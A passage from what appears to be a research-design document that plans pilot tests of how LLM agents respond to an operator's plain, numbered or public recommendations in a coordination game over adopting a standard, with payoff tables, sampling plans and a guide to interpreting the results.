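|---|---|---|---|
| L | Adopt | Stay out | The agent obeys the platform |
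| H | Adopt | Adopt | The agent distrusts the message |
| H | Don't adopt | Adopt | The agent obeys the platform |

In the running example, the best choice in these tests doesn't depend on what the other agents do, so any mistake must come from how the agent treats the message or from misunderstanding the payoffs. The operator can check whether the agent understands the payoffs by running the same tests without a recommendation.

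### A pilot with the running example

The main experiment can use the payoffs of the running example. The operator compares four policies, all of which always recommend adoption in H.

| Policy | How often it recommends adoption in L | Value if agents follow it | Value in the worst equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recommendations, optimistic | 95% | 8.85 | 0 |
| Plain recommendations, cautious | 50% | 7.50 | 0 |
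| Numbered messages | 50% | 7.50 | 7.50 |
| Public notice | 26% | 6.78 | 6.78 |

The numbered messages come from the cautious three-number policy. The cautious plain recommendations go out as often as the numbered messages, so any difference between the two policies comes from the numbers. With the numbered messages and the public notice, each invited agent expects to gain at least 0.1 by adopting if the reasoning works, so a small arithmetic error shouldn't change its choice.

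Each prompt should give the full table of gains and the exact rule, but use unfamiliar names so that the model doesn't recognise a textbook game. Some prompts should describe the other agents as copies of the model, some as different companies' models, and some should not say what they are. Half the prompts should also mention that an earlier launch ended with no adopters. *The Saga of KPR* reports that people who start near the best equilibrium tend to stay near it, so a bad start may matter too. A policy that works only when agents are optimistic should do much worse when the prompt mentions the failed launch.

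Each agent sees only its own message, so at this stage the operator can test agents separately instead of running whole games. It can send every message to every model many times and combine the answers into groups afterwards, much as Ballestero and colleagues calculated agreement from separate answers. Using 20 wordings and collecting 10 answers to each gives 200 answers per message. That is usually enough to tell an adoption rate of 90 percent from one of 80 percent, provided the wording makes little difference. The operator should also ask the agent how likely it thinks H is and how many others it expects to adopt. These questions should come after each choice, because asking beforehand might prompt the agent to reason more than it normally would.

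The main measure is the adoption rate for each message number, because it shows at which number agents stop adopting. If only holders of 1 adopt, the numbered messages are worth about 1.3 to the operator. If holders of 2 also adopt but holders of 3 don't, the value is about 3.8, which is less than the 6 the operator gets from publishing the state. If holders of 1 always adopt, holders of 2 and 3 must each adopt about 90 percent of the time for the numbered messages to be worth as much as a public notice that everyone follows.

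| Result | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| High adoption after every number, low after plain recommendations | The method works as predicted | Use numbered messages |
| High adoption after both | Agents coordinate well or simply obey | Check the obedience tests before relying on plain recommendations |
| High adoption after 1, low after 2 or 3 | Agents stop reasoning or don't expect others to continue | Use the public notice |
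| Lowest adoption after 1 | Agents think a 1 means going first and alone | Replace the numbers with neutral labels |
| Low adoption even after the public notice | Agents misjudge the odds or distrust the operator | Compare their stated beliefs with the correct ones |

The operator should also calculate adoption separately for each wording. An average of 50 percent could mean that agents choose almost at random, or that they all adopt under half of the wordings and none adopt under the rest. In the second case, copies make the same choice as each other, so the real launch, which will use one wording, could succeed or fail completely. The operator can combine answers from different models to see how much a mixed population reduces this risk.

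If the chain breaks, agents might still learn to adopt the standard by reading reports of how holders of each number behaved. The operator can test this by running groups for 12 rounds. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) hypothesises that models don't revise their beliefs about other players from round to round. If so, adoption would stay at its starting level.

Reports between rounds can be wrong. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) studies this in a stag hunt, a game in which players choose between a safe action and a joint action that benefits them only if enough others join. It separately records what agents choose, what later agents see, and whether enough of them join. The operator should keep the same three records to avoid mistaking a faulty report for a failure to coordinate.

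The pilot must also test whoever will make the real decision. If a model will decide, the operator should test the same version, with the same instructions and message channel as in the live system. If staff at each business will decide, they should take part in the pilot, since people may follow fewer steps of reasoning than the models they deploy.
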